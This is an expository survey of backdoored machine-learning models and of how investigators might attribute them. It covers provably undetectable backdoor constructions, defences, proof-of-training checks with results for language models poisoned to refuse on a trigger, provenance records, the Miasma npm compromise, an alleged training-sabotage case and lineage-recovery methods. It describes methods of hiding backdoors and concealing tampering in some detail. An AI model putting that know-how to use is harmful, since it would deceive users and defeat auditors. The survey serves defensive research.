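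An honest developer draws the random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The attacker's numbers look Gaussian too, but they contain a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can flip the classifier's answer on any input by shifting the input along it. Telling the two kinds of numbers apart without knowing the direction is called the continuous learning with errors problem. Earlier work had shown that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same family of problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The paper uses a different hardness assumption to give a similar proof for a more common design, networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units.

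These are small, old-fashioned models, and two papers from 2026 extend the guarantee to networks closer to those in use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, allow many layers, provided that the first is random, compresses its input and stays frozen during training. The later layers must not exaggerate or erase differences between inputs too much. Their backdoor lets the key holder alter any input while leaving the model's output almost the same, so the model treats two different inputs as near-identical. If the first layer takes n numbers and outputs m, the honest and backdoored models differ by at most

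$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(M_{\mathrm{honest}},\, M_{\mathrm{backdoored}}) = \tilde O\big(\sqrt{m/n}\big)$$

The total variation distance, d_TV, limits how well any test can tell the models apart, even one with unlimited computing power. Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound is useful only when the first layer compresses heavily. In the paper's demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, which makes the square root about 0.57. At that size the bound guarantees very little, and the paper leaves exact estimates to future work.

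In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) insert backdoors into already trained image classifiers, including modern vision transformers. The attacker makes a sparse change to some of the weights and hides it with random noise. Telling the change plus noise apart from noise alone is at least as hard as sparse PCA, which means finding a faint signal along a few unknown coordinates of random data. In their tests, Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some models but not others.

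That proof compares a backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original. An investigator who has the original weights can see at once that someone changed them, and would want to know why a company that claimed only to be republishing the model had added noise. The backdoored models were also between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the originals, a difference that anyone with both files could measure. So the theorem hinders a customer with a single file much more than an investigator who can collect several.

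### How far the proofs reach

None of these white-box results covers a large language model trained in the usual way. Developers start such a model from random weights and then adjust nearly all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights could survive this training. A white-box proof that does extend to language models relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this technique remains far from practical, and that even the honest models in those proofs must contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor who found such circuits in an ordinary chatbot would have good reason to be suspicious.

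The proofs also require an attacker with a lot of control, including over the developer's random numbers, which someone who plants poisoned pages on the web doesn't have. The 2022 paper suggests that a backdoor planted by poisoning the data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical defences can pick up the traces. In the five-party example, the white-box result for random features is a reason to worry about whoever ran the training or supplied the software that generated the random numbers. The supplier could hold the key even if the trainer followed the procedure honestly.

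Checking the randomness would close this gap. The customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. Proof that the trainer ran the right code on the right data would not suffice, because both are genuine in this attack. This matters for the proofs of training that some researchers want developers to keep. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such verification suits a customer who is only buying computing power, but is much harder when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise and has no fixed procedure to check against.

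### Judging one suspicious input

These undetectability proofs concern an examiner who has a model but has seen no sign of trouble. But E has a particular input and the bad output it produced. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game between an attacker and a defender to study whether having a particular input to examine makes detection easier.

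The attacker picks a distribution of inputs, D, and an honest function f that answers yes or no. Chance then picks the trigger, x*, and the attacker has to produce a backdoored function f* satisfying

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The backdoored function f* is almost always right but is wrong on the trigger. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or f* with its trigger, and must tell which pair it was given. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it after seeing everything else could make the two cases look the same.

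If computing power is no object, the defender's best achievable success rate is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

where VC(F), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defence is to train fresh copies on small random samples of the suspect function's own answers, then let the copies vote on the suspicious input. Most samples will miss the few inputs that the attacker altered. If the copies outvote the suspect function, the input is probably a trigger.

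Checking whether a suspicious input triggers a backdoor works well for simple classes of models but badly for flexible ones. A class that is easy to learn from examples is also easy to defend. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because a branch that affects very few inputs must be long. But for general circuits, if obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no feasible defender does noticeably better than random guessing. Neural networks can imitate circuits, so even a defender who has a suspicious input may not be able to tell whether it triggers a backdoor.

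Christiano and colleagues suggest that a developer worried about its own model could get around this with access to the whole training process, which might reveal the trigger despite any obfuscation. In their impossibility proof, the defender loses because it lacks information about how the backdoored function was made. If it knew one secret value used to make the function, it could easily spot the trigger. A, B, C or D might have this kind of information, but E does not.

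### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company that only wants a safe model may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to washing one's hands without first checking for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never learns which inputs were bad. An attacker who had sabotaged one particular sum would gain nothing, because the user never gives the program those two numbers to add.

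For models, the aim is an output that is essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. Write G for the distribution of cleaned models and G_ideal for a distribution that the defender chose without reference to the supplied model. In the strongest version,

$$\mathrm{TV}(G,\, G_{\mathrm{ideal}}) \le \mathrm{negl}(s)$$

where s is a security parameter. The proofs achieve this when the correct answers come close to a function with a few strong components, such as a shallow decision tree. They give weaker guarantees when the answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula. In the basic linear case the method needs no new labelled data, but it can magnify the model's ordinary errors roughly in proportion to the number of input variables.

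Cleaning a model cannot work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs provide no information about the suspicious one, and cleaning the model takes about as many examples as training a new one. The 2022 paper proposed averaging the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of each input, but a malicious trainer who knows how much noise to expect can defeat this by corrupting the model's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

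A perfectly cleaned model is independent of the model it came from, so it presumably contains no trace of the tampering for investigators to examine. E should therefore save an untouched copy of the original file before trying to repair anything.

### A trigger as evidence of who holds the key

Using a backdoor means sending a trigger to someone who may log it. If the backdoor is non-replicable, only someone with the signing key could have made a new trigger. A backdoor that nobody could have detected before it was used may therefore be traceable afterwards. This is an inference from the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, who did not set out to apply them to investigations.

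Suppose E's logs contain a document with a valid signature hidden in it, and investigators later find a signing key on a suspect's server. They can use the key to make a new trigger and try it on the model. If the trigger works, the suspect's key controls the backdoor, since coincidence is not a serious explanation.

Even so, neither a valid trigger nor possession of the key proves who inserted the backdoor. The loan applicants who bought altered applications would all have submitted valid triggers without holding the key. Anyone can also resend an old trigger, since the guarantee covers only new ones. Someone who does hold the key may have bought or stolen it. The key doesn't identify its owner, so the evidence is useful only if investigators find the key in somebody's possession, which a careful attacker would try to prevent.

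The random-feature backdoor gives weaker evidence of who inserted it. Its trigger is always the same shift, so anyone who sees one original input and its triggered version can work out the key and could be responsible for any later use. Bogdanov and colleagues report that people without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples against that model than the key provides, so even the first use is ambiguous. The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Without one, an attacker has to choose between hiding the backdoor from inspectors and keeping control of it after the first use.

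Bogdanov and colleagues come closest to making the link between a key and its owner explicit. They suggest using their backdoor as proof of who trained a model. The trainer can produce a short proof π that a public test V always accepts, and for a proof π′ made by anyone else with feasible computing power,

$$\Pr[V(M,\pi')=1] \le \frac{1}{n^{\omega(1)}}$$

where M is the model and the right-hand side is again negligible. Honest models of this type also contain pairs of inputs that the model can barely tell apart. The existence of such a pair therefore proves nothing, but knowing one is strong evidence of having planted it or of having learned it from whoever did. Showing the pair gives it away, although the paper suggests a cryptographic technique, the zero-knowledge proof, that would let the trainer demonstrate knowledge of it repeatedly without revealing it.

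A trainer would offer such a proof to claim credit for a model, but a guilty trainer could stay silent. The proof would also link the trainer only to the random first layer. If A added that layer as an ownership mark and B later trained the model to leak passwords, A could prove that it made the layer and still be innocent of the leak.

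## Records made during development as the basis for attribution

An ownership proof helps an investigator only if the trainer chooses to produce it. An investigator can use a record made during training without the trainer's cooperation, as long as someone else holds a copy. This is why some researchers think attribution depends mostly on what the parties recorded before anything went wrong.

The finished weights mix the work of A, B, C and D, and may contain a backdoor that no feasible test can detect. Records can separate the four contributions because each party makes its own. The other approaches need records too. The method from Shan's group needs the original dataset and the names of its suppliers, and FLForensics needs saved updates. Records made before an incident are also more reliable, because an innocent developer has no reason to falsify them and a guilty one has to do so without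 knowing what evidence others will later compare them with.

In an ideal chain, each party i would sign a statement about its own stage:

$$s_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_i}\big(h(x_{i-1}),\; r_i,\; h(x_i)\big)$$

Here x_{i−1} is the file the party received, x_i is the file it passed on, h is a hash function, r_i describes what the party did, and k_i is its signing key. If the last hash in B's statement matches the first hash in C's, nobody altered the model between B and C. Existing tools each provide part of this scheme.

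### Hashes and signatures

Nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same cryptographic hash as an existing one. If the hash of E's copy matches the hash of the file D uploaded, the two files are identical. The match doesn't show who made the file or whether it was safe. It is also no evidence that the file is D's if E got the hash from somewhere the attacker could change it, since an intruder who replaces a model on a web page can also replace the hash beside it.

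A signature links the file to a key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so the signature covers the chat template as well as the weights. E's check would fail if an intruder changed D's template after D had signed the package, but it would succeed if D changed the template before signing.

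Protecting signing keys is a burden, so the tool also works with Sigstore, a free public signing service. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a short-lived key to that account. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. An investigator can use the entry to establish that somebody with access to the account signed this exact file at about this time. The signer may not have been the account's owner, and may not have known what was in the file.

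### Ingredient lists and build records

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. Software companies already use two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, with fields where the developer of an AI model can name its base model and datasets. This gives an investigator a list of suspects. A bill of materials for Cursor's Composer 2 would have listed Kimi K2.5 as its base model from the start.

However, the developer writes the list and may leave something out deliberately, carelessly or out of ignorance. For example, B might list its teacher agent's recordings as its own data without knowing that a hostile web page had shaped them. B's signature on the list would prove that B made the claim, but not that the claim was true.

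Build provenance depends less on trusting the developer. Under the software security framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the service that builds a program issues a signed statement of the source code and instructions it used and the output it produced. This approach would suit D's compression job, which is short and automatic and has one main input. It is harder to apply to months of pretraining on a company's private machines, where the developer may also run the service that issues the statement.

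### Valid provenance on malicious packages

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of JavaScript packages from the software company Red Hat, as part of a campaign known as Miasma. The malicious versions stole passwords and keys. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports 32 affected packages. The packages were ordinary software rather than AI models, but the malicious versions carried valid SLSA provenance.

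BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how this happened. The attackers controlled a maintainer's account on GitHub, where Red Hat keeps the code. They could not push changes to the main branch without review, so they created temporary branches, each with a counterfeit release script. The package registry, npm, checked that each release came from the right organisation, repository and script filename, but did not check the branch. The build service ran the counterfeit script and issued a genuine record of having done so. SANS Internet Storm Center also reports that the malicious releases had valid provenance.

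For one package, the provenance even included the branch name that exposed the attack, oidc-61fff775. The branch had existed for about a second. npm later removed the package, but the entry remains in Sigstore's public log. Anybody who had compared that branch with the one Red Hat normally releases from would have noticed the problem. BoostSecurity points out that the usual check only confirms that a package has provenance from the expected repository.

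These records led investigators to the repository, the commit and the account, but attackers had taken over the account from its owner. BoostSecurity suspected that malware had stolen the maintainer's credentials but could not confirm this from outside. Red Hat, which could examine its own machines, found that a malicious extension for the VS Code editor had compromised the account, and that the attackers first used it to inject code on 29 May. Neither report identifies the attackers. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* names a group called TeamPCP, but it also reports that the toolkit became public in May, so somebody else could have used it.

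Some records from the campaign were false. According to NSFOCUS, a malicious commit to a Microsoft repository was dated 2020 and described a change that it did not contain. The version-control system Git lets whoever makes a commit set its date and author. BoostSecurity instead relied on GitHub's activity records, which list the account that logged in. An investigator should give more weight to entries that the suspect could not have written.

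### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can record which program a machine ran, so a verifier need not trust the machine's operator. The processor hashes the code it loads into a protected area, called a secure enclave, and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer can then be confident that this program ran on a genuine chip. If the program also hashes its inputs and outputs, the signed report links a model to a particular dataset and training script. CalTrain used a secure enclave to link training examples to their contributors.

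Attestation would have helped with the tampered rollout buffer that Vyas's group studied if the hash covered the training libraries. The hash would not have matched that of the official release, so an investigator could have told that somebody had changed the software before the run.

It would not have helped with poisoned web pages in A's training text, because the approved program would have run correctly on the data it received. It also would not expose a random-number backdoor of the kind Goldwasser's group described if the program took its random numbers from an untrusted source. The verifier has to trust that nobody has broken the chip's protections and that somebody has read the approved program closely enough to know what it does.

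### Repeating part of the training

A verifier can go further by repeating some of the training to see whether the same weights come out. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer hands over a series

$$\{(W_i, I_i, A_i)\}_{i=0}^{T}$$

where W_i is a saved copy of the weights, I_i identifies the training examples used to obtain it, and A_i holds other information, such as the optimiser's state. The verifier starts from one saved copy, trains on the listed examples and rejects the proof if the result is too far from the next saved copy. Checking every interval means repeating the whole run, which is very expensive for a large model. Developers may also be reluctant to reveal their intermediate weights.

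*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents checks intended to require less computation. It defines a "proof-of-training-data" as any procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. In one method, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance and so cannot pick a convenient one later. In another, the verifier tests whether a given example was included in training, which is possible because a model temporarily fits its training examples unusually well. The procedures caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

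*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the earlier methods are too slow for language models and miss backdoors, which may change the weights only slightly. Its protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), checks training one step at a time, as it happens. A step is one update of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. The trainer, Bob, might be an engineer at B, and the auditor, Alice, might be his supervisor.

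Both begin with the same saved weights, W_t. Bob trains for one step on a batch d with learning rate η, which in simplified form gives

$$W_{t+1}^{\mathrm{Bob}} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla_W \mathcal{L}(W_t; d)$$

He sends Alice the new weights and a complete recipe: the batch of data, the model's architecture, the loss function, the optimiser, the random seeds and, where relevant, the software and hardware settings. Alice repeats the step from W_t but updates only the model's last layer or last few layers, which the paper labels r. She accepts Bob's step if

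$$\big\lVert W_{t+1}^{(r),\,\mathrm{Alice}} - W_{t+1}^{(r),\,\mathrm{Bob}} \big\rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

Freezing the earlier layers doesn't affect this comparison, because both gradients are computed from the same weights. If Bob was honest, the two results should differ only by small numerical errors. Alice measures the usual size of these errors by running honest training several times, and sets ε at a high quantile of the differences.

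If a developer trains on a poisoned batch but reports a clean one, the model's weights will move in a different direction than the clean batch would have moved them. Seddik and colleagues found that the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, was especially sensitive to such a substitution.

### What PoTS detected

Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using batches of 16,384 tokens. In one attack, a trigger made the model refuse legitimate requests. The table shows how often the models refused, with and without the trigger, when 10% or 25% of each batch was poisoned.

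| Model | 10% poisoned, with trigger | 10% poisoned, without | 25% poisoned, with trigger | 25% poisoned, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 56.4% | 7.7% | 88.1% | 32.0% |
| Falcon 3, 1B | 42.7% | 11.3% | 69.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 15.7% | 5.6% | 69.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 24.5% | 8.7% | 84.1% | 46.4% |

The second attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, but it hardly worked as a backdoor. With 75% of each batch poisoned, for example, the Llama model complied 58.9% of the time with the trigger and 56.5% without it. The refusal results are therefore the better test.

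The researchers measured detection by dividing the distance between Alice's weights and a dishonest Bob's by the distance between Alice's and an honest Bob's. An honest step gives a ratio near 1. When Alice recomputed only the last layer, the ratio rose clearly at 10% poisoning for every model except Llama, where it rose only at 50%. Recomputing a few more layers made the attack on Llama detectable at low poisoning rates.

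Bob might also report one step and secretly run others. On the smaller Qwen model, three hidden poisoned steps produced more than three times the distance of a single poisoned step. But Alice has to check each step separately. When she repeated several steps at once on Llama, detection got worse because her frozen early layers fell further behind Bob's.

The paper reports these ratios but no false-alarm rate, which would matter a lot in a run with many steps. If Alice set ε so that 99.9% of honest steps passed, she would still reject about ten honest steps in 10,000. A single rejection would therefore be a reason to repeat the step in full before accusing Bob.

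Checking a step was at best about three times faster than training it, so checking every step would add at least a third to the total computation. Much larger speedups seem unlikely with this design, because Alice still has to run each example through the whole model, which is usually about a third of the work in a training step.

She could instead check steps at random, as Seddik and colleagues suggest. If she checks a share q of the steps and Bob poisons k of them, the chance that she checks none of the poisoned steps is about (1 − q)^k. With one step in ten checked and 40 poisoned, that chance is about 1.5%. She could run the checks after an incident only if somebody had kept the weights from before and after each step. For a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, the weights from 10,000 steps would take up about 140 terabytes, not counting the optimiser's state.

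Alice also needs the same hardware as Bob to use PoTS, and the method is poorly suited to LoRA adapters, which usually leave the last layer unchanged. Seddik and colleagues have not tested it on pretraining, reinforcement learning or large models. The comparison covers only the layers that Alice recomputes, so if Bob edited an earlier layer directly, the edit would pass the check and become part of the next step's starting point. Alice would have to repeat some steps in full to catch it.

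The protocol tests whether Bob reported what he did. If he trained on a poisoned batch and reported it truthfully, he would pass, whether he had poisoned it himself or a supplier had deceived him. The record would not show who supplied the poisoned examples, but it would contain them and the step at which the model learned from them. An investigator could search it with the traceback methods and be confident that Bob had not swapped the dataset after the incident.

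### The evidence in ByteDance's sabotage case

In August 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern, Keyu Tian, for interfering with colleagues' training runs. The case concerned sabotage rather than a backdoor, but the company also had to determine who had changed a model's training. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (TechNode, 2024) reports that the company claimed 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages for tampering in June and July, and that Tian repeatedly denied involvement. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), cites people inside ByteDance who said that Tian had blamed another intern.

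Most of the public evidence comes from former colleagues, who released their account in October 2026 after Tian discussed the case on a podcast. Another Phoenix (凤凰网) article, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), summarises both sides. By the colleagues' account, the team was investigating a failed run on 30 July 2024 when it happened to find altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, the library it used for training. According to the login records, only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The colleagues say that the next day the team found scripts in Tian's personal directory that it connected to earlier failures.

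Tian now admits to interfering but disputes the extent. On the podcast, he said he had stopped or frozen one colleague's jobs about five times in ten days because that colleague had been shutting down other people's work. The former colleagues allege that he tampered with two projects between March and July.

A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and a public apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Five people signed the colleagues' account, according to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Their allegations are detailed but give only one side's version.

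If the allegations are true, the team's usual records did not reveal the tampering for months. An anonymous report, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, alleges that the code changes were made inside Docker containers (packaged software environments), which Git did not track. According to the Huxiu article, the colleagues found one script that doubled the size of each training step while the log showed normal values. They also found one that shuffled the data according to the current time, so the team could not reproduce a fault by running the job again. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) also alleges that scripts restored the modification times of the files they replaced, which made the failures look random.

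None of these records covered what had changed. Hashing every library file at the start of each job, and storing the hashes where team members could not edit them, would have exposed the altered copy of PyTorch. A file with changed contents has a different hash even if its date is restored. The hashes would not have shown who altered the file.

The login records narrowed that down to an account on one machine, but did not show what the person did there. They support the allegations about late July much better than those about March. The scripts and Tian's partial admission make the case considerably stronger, but the admission covers only the interference he describes.

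### What open-weight releases carry

In 2026, people who download an open-weight model can usually count on only the weakest of these records. Hugging Face lists a SHA-256 hash for large files and keeps a history of uploads to each repository. Signing is optional, and although NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025, a typical community upload comes with little more than the hash and an account name.

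The gaps in documentation found by Laufer's and Longpre's groups give some idea of how much work remains, although their surveys did not measure the use of signatures. A complete public bill of materials would have to disclose the training data, and most downloads in 2025 were of models that did not disclose it. A few developers publish much more. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models, which gives outsiders much of what they would need to repeat part of the training.

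Better records from the original developers would not be enough, because every later change to a file changes its hash. A's signature doesn't cover D's compressed version. Community members produce most compressed versions, and each of them would have to publish a signed statement identifying the file they started from.

Compression and merging are the easiest stages to document well. They take far less computing power than training and often give the same result when repeated. If D published the hash of its full-precision file, its software version and its settings, anyone with that file could repeat the compression and compare the hashes. A match would show that D had added nothing to the weights. C could do the same for its merge if it had kept the adapter.

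E can probably confirm that it downloaded the file in D's repository, and see which account uploaded it and when. If D has published nothing about where the file came from, E has no signed link to C, B or A. Someone will then have to work out the model's ancestry from the models' weights and behaviour.

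## Can a model's ancestry be established without records?

To find when a backdoor entered a model, investigators need to compare earlier and later versions, so they must first know which files are versions of it. Without signed records, the usual method is to read what uploaders wrote. For example, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) built a family network from the Hugging Face tags that name a model's base, and used several metadata fields because any one could be incomplete.

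Uploaders fill in these tags voluntarily, and the tags can be wrong. *Spanner* compared the weights of public models and found several whose listed parents may be incorrect. Researchers' labels can be wrong too. One benchmark for lineage methods listed a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, although the model's card names a different parent.

Without reliable tags, an investigator has to work out whether two models are related, which came first, and how a larger set of models fits into a family tree.

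### Whether two models are related

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the obvious test of ancestry is to compare two models' weights directly. This test fails if somebody reorders one model's neurons, which moves its weights to different positions without changing its behaviour. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, shuffled neurons in fine-tuned versions of four public models, and a direct comparison lost more than 93% of its signal each time.

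Their alternative, the centred residual signature, is unaffected by reordering. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which takes a vector of d numbers and adds a correction to it. Within a block, one matrix, W_in, reads from the vector and another, W_out, writes the correction back. Their product, M, stays the same when the neurons between them change places. Thakur and Khoury split it into two parts:

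$$M = W_{\mathrm{out}}W_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\,I + R$$

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and I is the identity matrix. The first part scales every number in the vector equally. Training produces a similar part in unrelated models, so it doesn't indicate ancestry, and a test based on it alone did slightly worse than guessing. Thakur and Khoury subtract it and keep the remainder, R, which is specific to one model and its descendants.

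They rescale each block's remainder to a vector φ of length 1, match the blocks of the two models, X and Y, and average the cosine similarities over all N blocks:

$$\mathcal{L}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\langle \varphi_i^{X},\, \varphi_{\pi(i)}^{Y}\big\rangle$$

where π(i) is the block in Y that matches block i in X. A score near 1 means that the models share an ancestor, and a score near 0 means that they do not. A distilled student scores about 0.002, like any unrelated model, because it inherits none of its teacher's weights. It may still have learned a backdoor from the teacher, so a score near zero does not clear the teacher.

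The score perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs in a test of 45 pairs of small language models, with about 30 million parameters each. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, after pruning had removed 70% of the weights, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.004. Thakur and Khoury then compared LLaMA-2 7B with ten public models. Two fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99, and Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of the seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004. This gap is persuasive, but the formal guarantee is weak. The method sets its threshold at the highest score among known unrelated models, and with seven of them, it can guarantee only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight.

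The signature works only for models with the same number of blocks and the same vector size. *Spanner* removes this restriction by describing each layer in terms of the tokens that both models' vocabularies contain. On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, it had an AUROC of 0.991, but it missed Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made from a larger Llama model by pruning and then long distillation. Similar training data does not seem to cause false matches. Two Pythia models trained on nearly identical data scored almost as far apart as the scale allows.

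*Spanner* can compare 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another in about 17 hours for $30, not counting downloads, so E could afford to check D's file against all the popular base models.

### Which model came first

These scores are the same in both directions, so they cannot show whether D's model came from A's or A's from D's. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) proposed an early solution called MoTHer. It links models whose weights are close together and chooses the direction of each link from the weights' kurtosis, a statistic that reflects how many extreme values they include. It then finds the directed tree that best fits both the distances and the kurtosis.

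MoTHer did very well on models that its developers had trained for the purpose. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a more varied collection of image classifiers, with ten pretrained models and twelve descendants of each. MoTHer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.817 when the descendants were successive snapshots of a training run. It fell below 0.1 when they differed in random seed, learning rate or final layer, and to zero when they differed in training algorithm. Accuracy stayed at about 99% throughout, but only 120 of the 16,770 possible parent-child links were real, so a method that predicted no links would have been right more than 99% of the time.

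Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, determine direction with the help of a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose that B and an outsider, W, have each fine-tuned A's model. Starting from A's weights, B's and W's lie in different directions, because the two fine-tuning runs changed the weights in different ways. Starting from B's weights, both A's and W's lie back in roughly the direction B came from. The method measures this with the cosine

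$$C(X;Y,W) = \frac{\langle \theta_Y-\theta_X,\; \theta_W-\theta_X\rangle}{\lVert\theta_Y-\theta_X\rVert\,\lVert\theta_W-\theta_X\rVert}$$

where θ stands for a model's weights. It calculates the cosine from each end of the pair and picks the model with the lower value as the parent. If the two fine-tuning runs made equally large changes in perpendicular directions, the value would be 0 at the parent and about 0.71 at the child. In real language models, the averages were 0.023 and 0.553.

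The rule gives the right answer when

$$\rho < \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

where ρ is the cosine between the child's and the witness's changes, and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. It can therefore fail when the two changes are alike or when the child changed much less than the witness. A small edit that did little except insert a backdoor might be such a case.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness, it chose the right direction of descent 95.3% of the time, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. A variant that uses only the main directions of change identified the base model in all 16 families. MoTHer did so in three, and its kurtosis rule got 74.4% of the directions of descent right. But the correct answers came from Hugging Face model cards and descriptions, so the figures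 measure agreement with the records that the method would replace. Most of the models were only one step from their base, and Li and colleagues did not test deliberate tampering.

A chain like the one from A to D is harder. Suppose that B fine-tunes A's model, C fine-tunes B's, and the two changes are equal in size and perpendicular. With C's model as the witness, the cosine is 0.71 at A and 0 at B, so the rule would wrongly make B the parent of A, because the middle model looks like the parent of both other models. In this example, using an outsider's fine-tune of A's model as the witness would give the right answer for both steps. Li and colleagues use a separate score for chains, which requires knowing the base model. It correctly ordered all five of the three-step chains they built.

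Knowing the direction still leaves open whether anyone came in between. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, address this by constructing an extra model from the supposed parent, P, and child, C:

$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C$$

where θ₀ is the parent's weights before its own training. This extra model represents what fine-tuning changed. The method gives all three models the same inputs and uses a trained network to turn their responses into vectors. If C really came from P, the vectors for the child and the extra model should together resemble the parent's.

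In families of image classifiers, similarity scores peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, while scores for unrelated models were mostly below 0.2. Grandparents also scored higher than unrelated models in a family of image generators. E could therefore treat a score in the grandparent range as a sign that D had left somebody out of the model's history. On two language-model families from Hugging Face, the method recognised 97% and 99% of true relationships, with false-positive rates of 2% and 1%. But for language models Shang and colleagues used siblings as a stand-in for grandparents, so using the scores to detect a missing developer remains untested on the kind of model E has. The method needs the parent's starting weights and known parent-child pairs for training.

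### Rebuilding a tree without the weights

B might offer its model only through an online service. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, need only log-likelihoods, which measure how probable a model considers a given answer. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable, and later descendants should keep some of that increase. For each task τ that somebody might have used for fine-tuning, the method compares a possible parent, f, with a model, m:

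$$\delta_\tau = \bar S_m(\tau) - \bar S_f(\tau)$$

Each term on the right is the average log-likelihood per token that one of the two models gives to the answers in a set of example questions for the task. If f is the parent of m, only the task used to train m should show a large increase. If f is a grandparent, two tasks should. If f is a descendant or a sibling, at least one task should show a decrease. The score for each possible link captures this pattern:

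$$s(f\to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\big(\delta_{(2)},\, |\delta_{\min}|\big)$$

Here δ₍₁₎ and δ₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest values, and δ_min is the smallest. An algorithm then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 family trees of seven or nine models from three base models of 3 or 8 billion parameters. The method identified 74% of the parents when it used examples from the training data. With similar examples from outside the training data, it identified 55.8%, compared with 50.7% for a simpler comparison of outputs and at most 17% for guessing. On the trees of 8-billion-parameter models, it identified only 23.3% with the new examples, less than the 33.3% it would have scored by assuming that every model came directly from the base.

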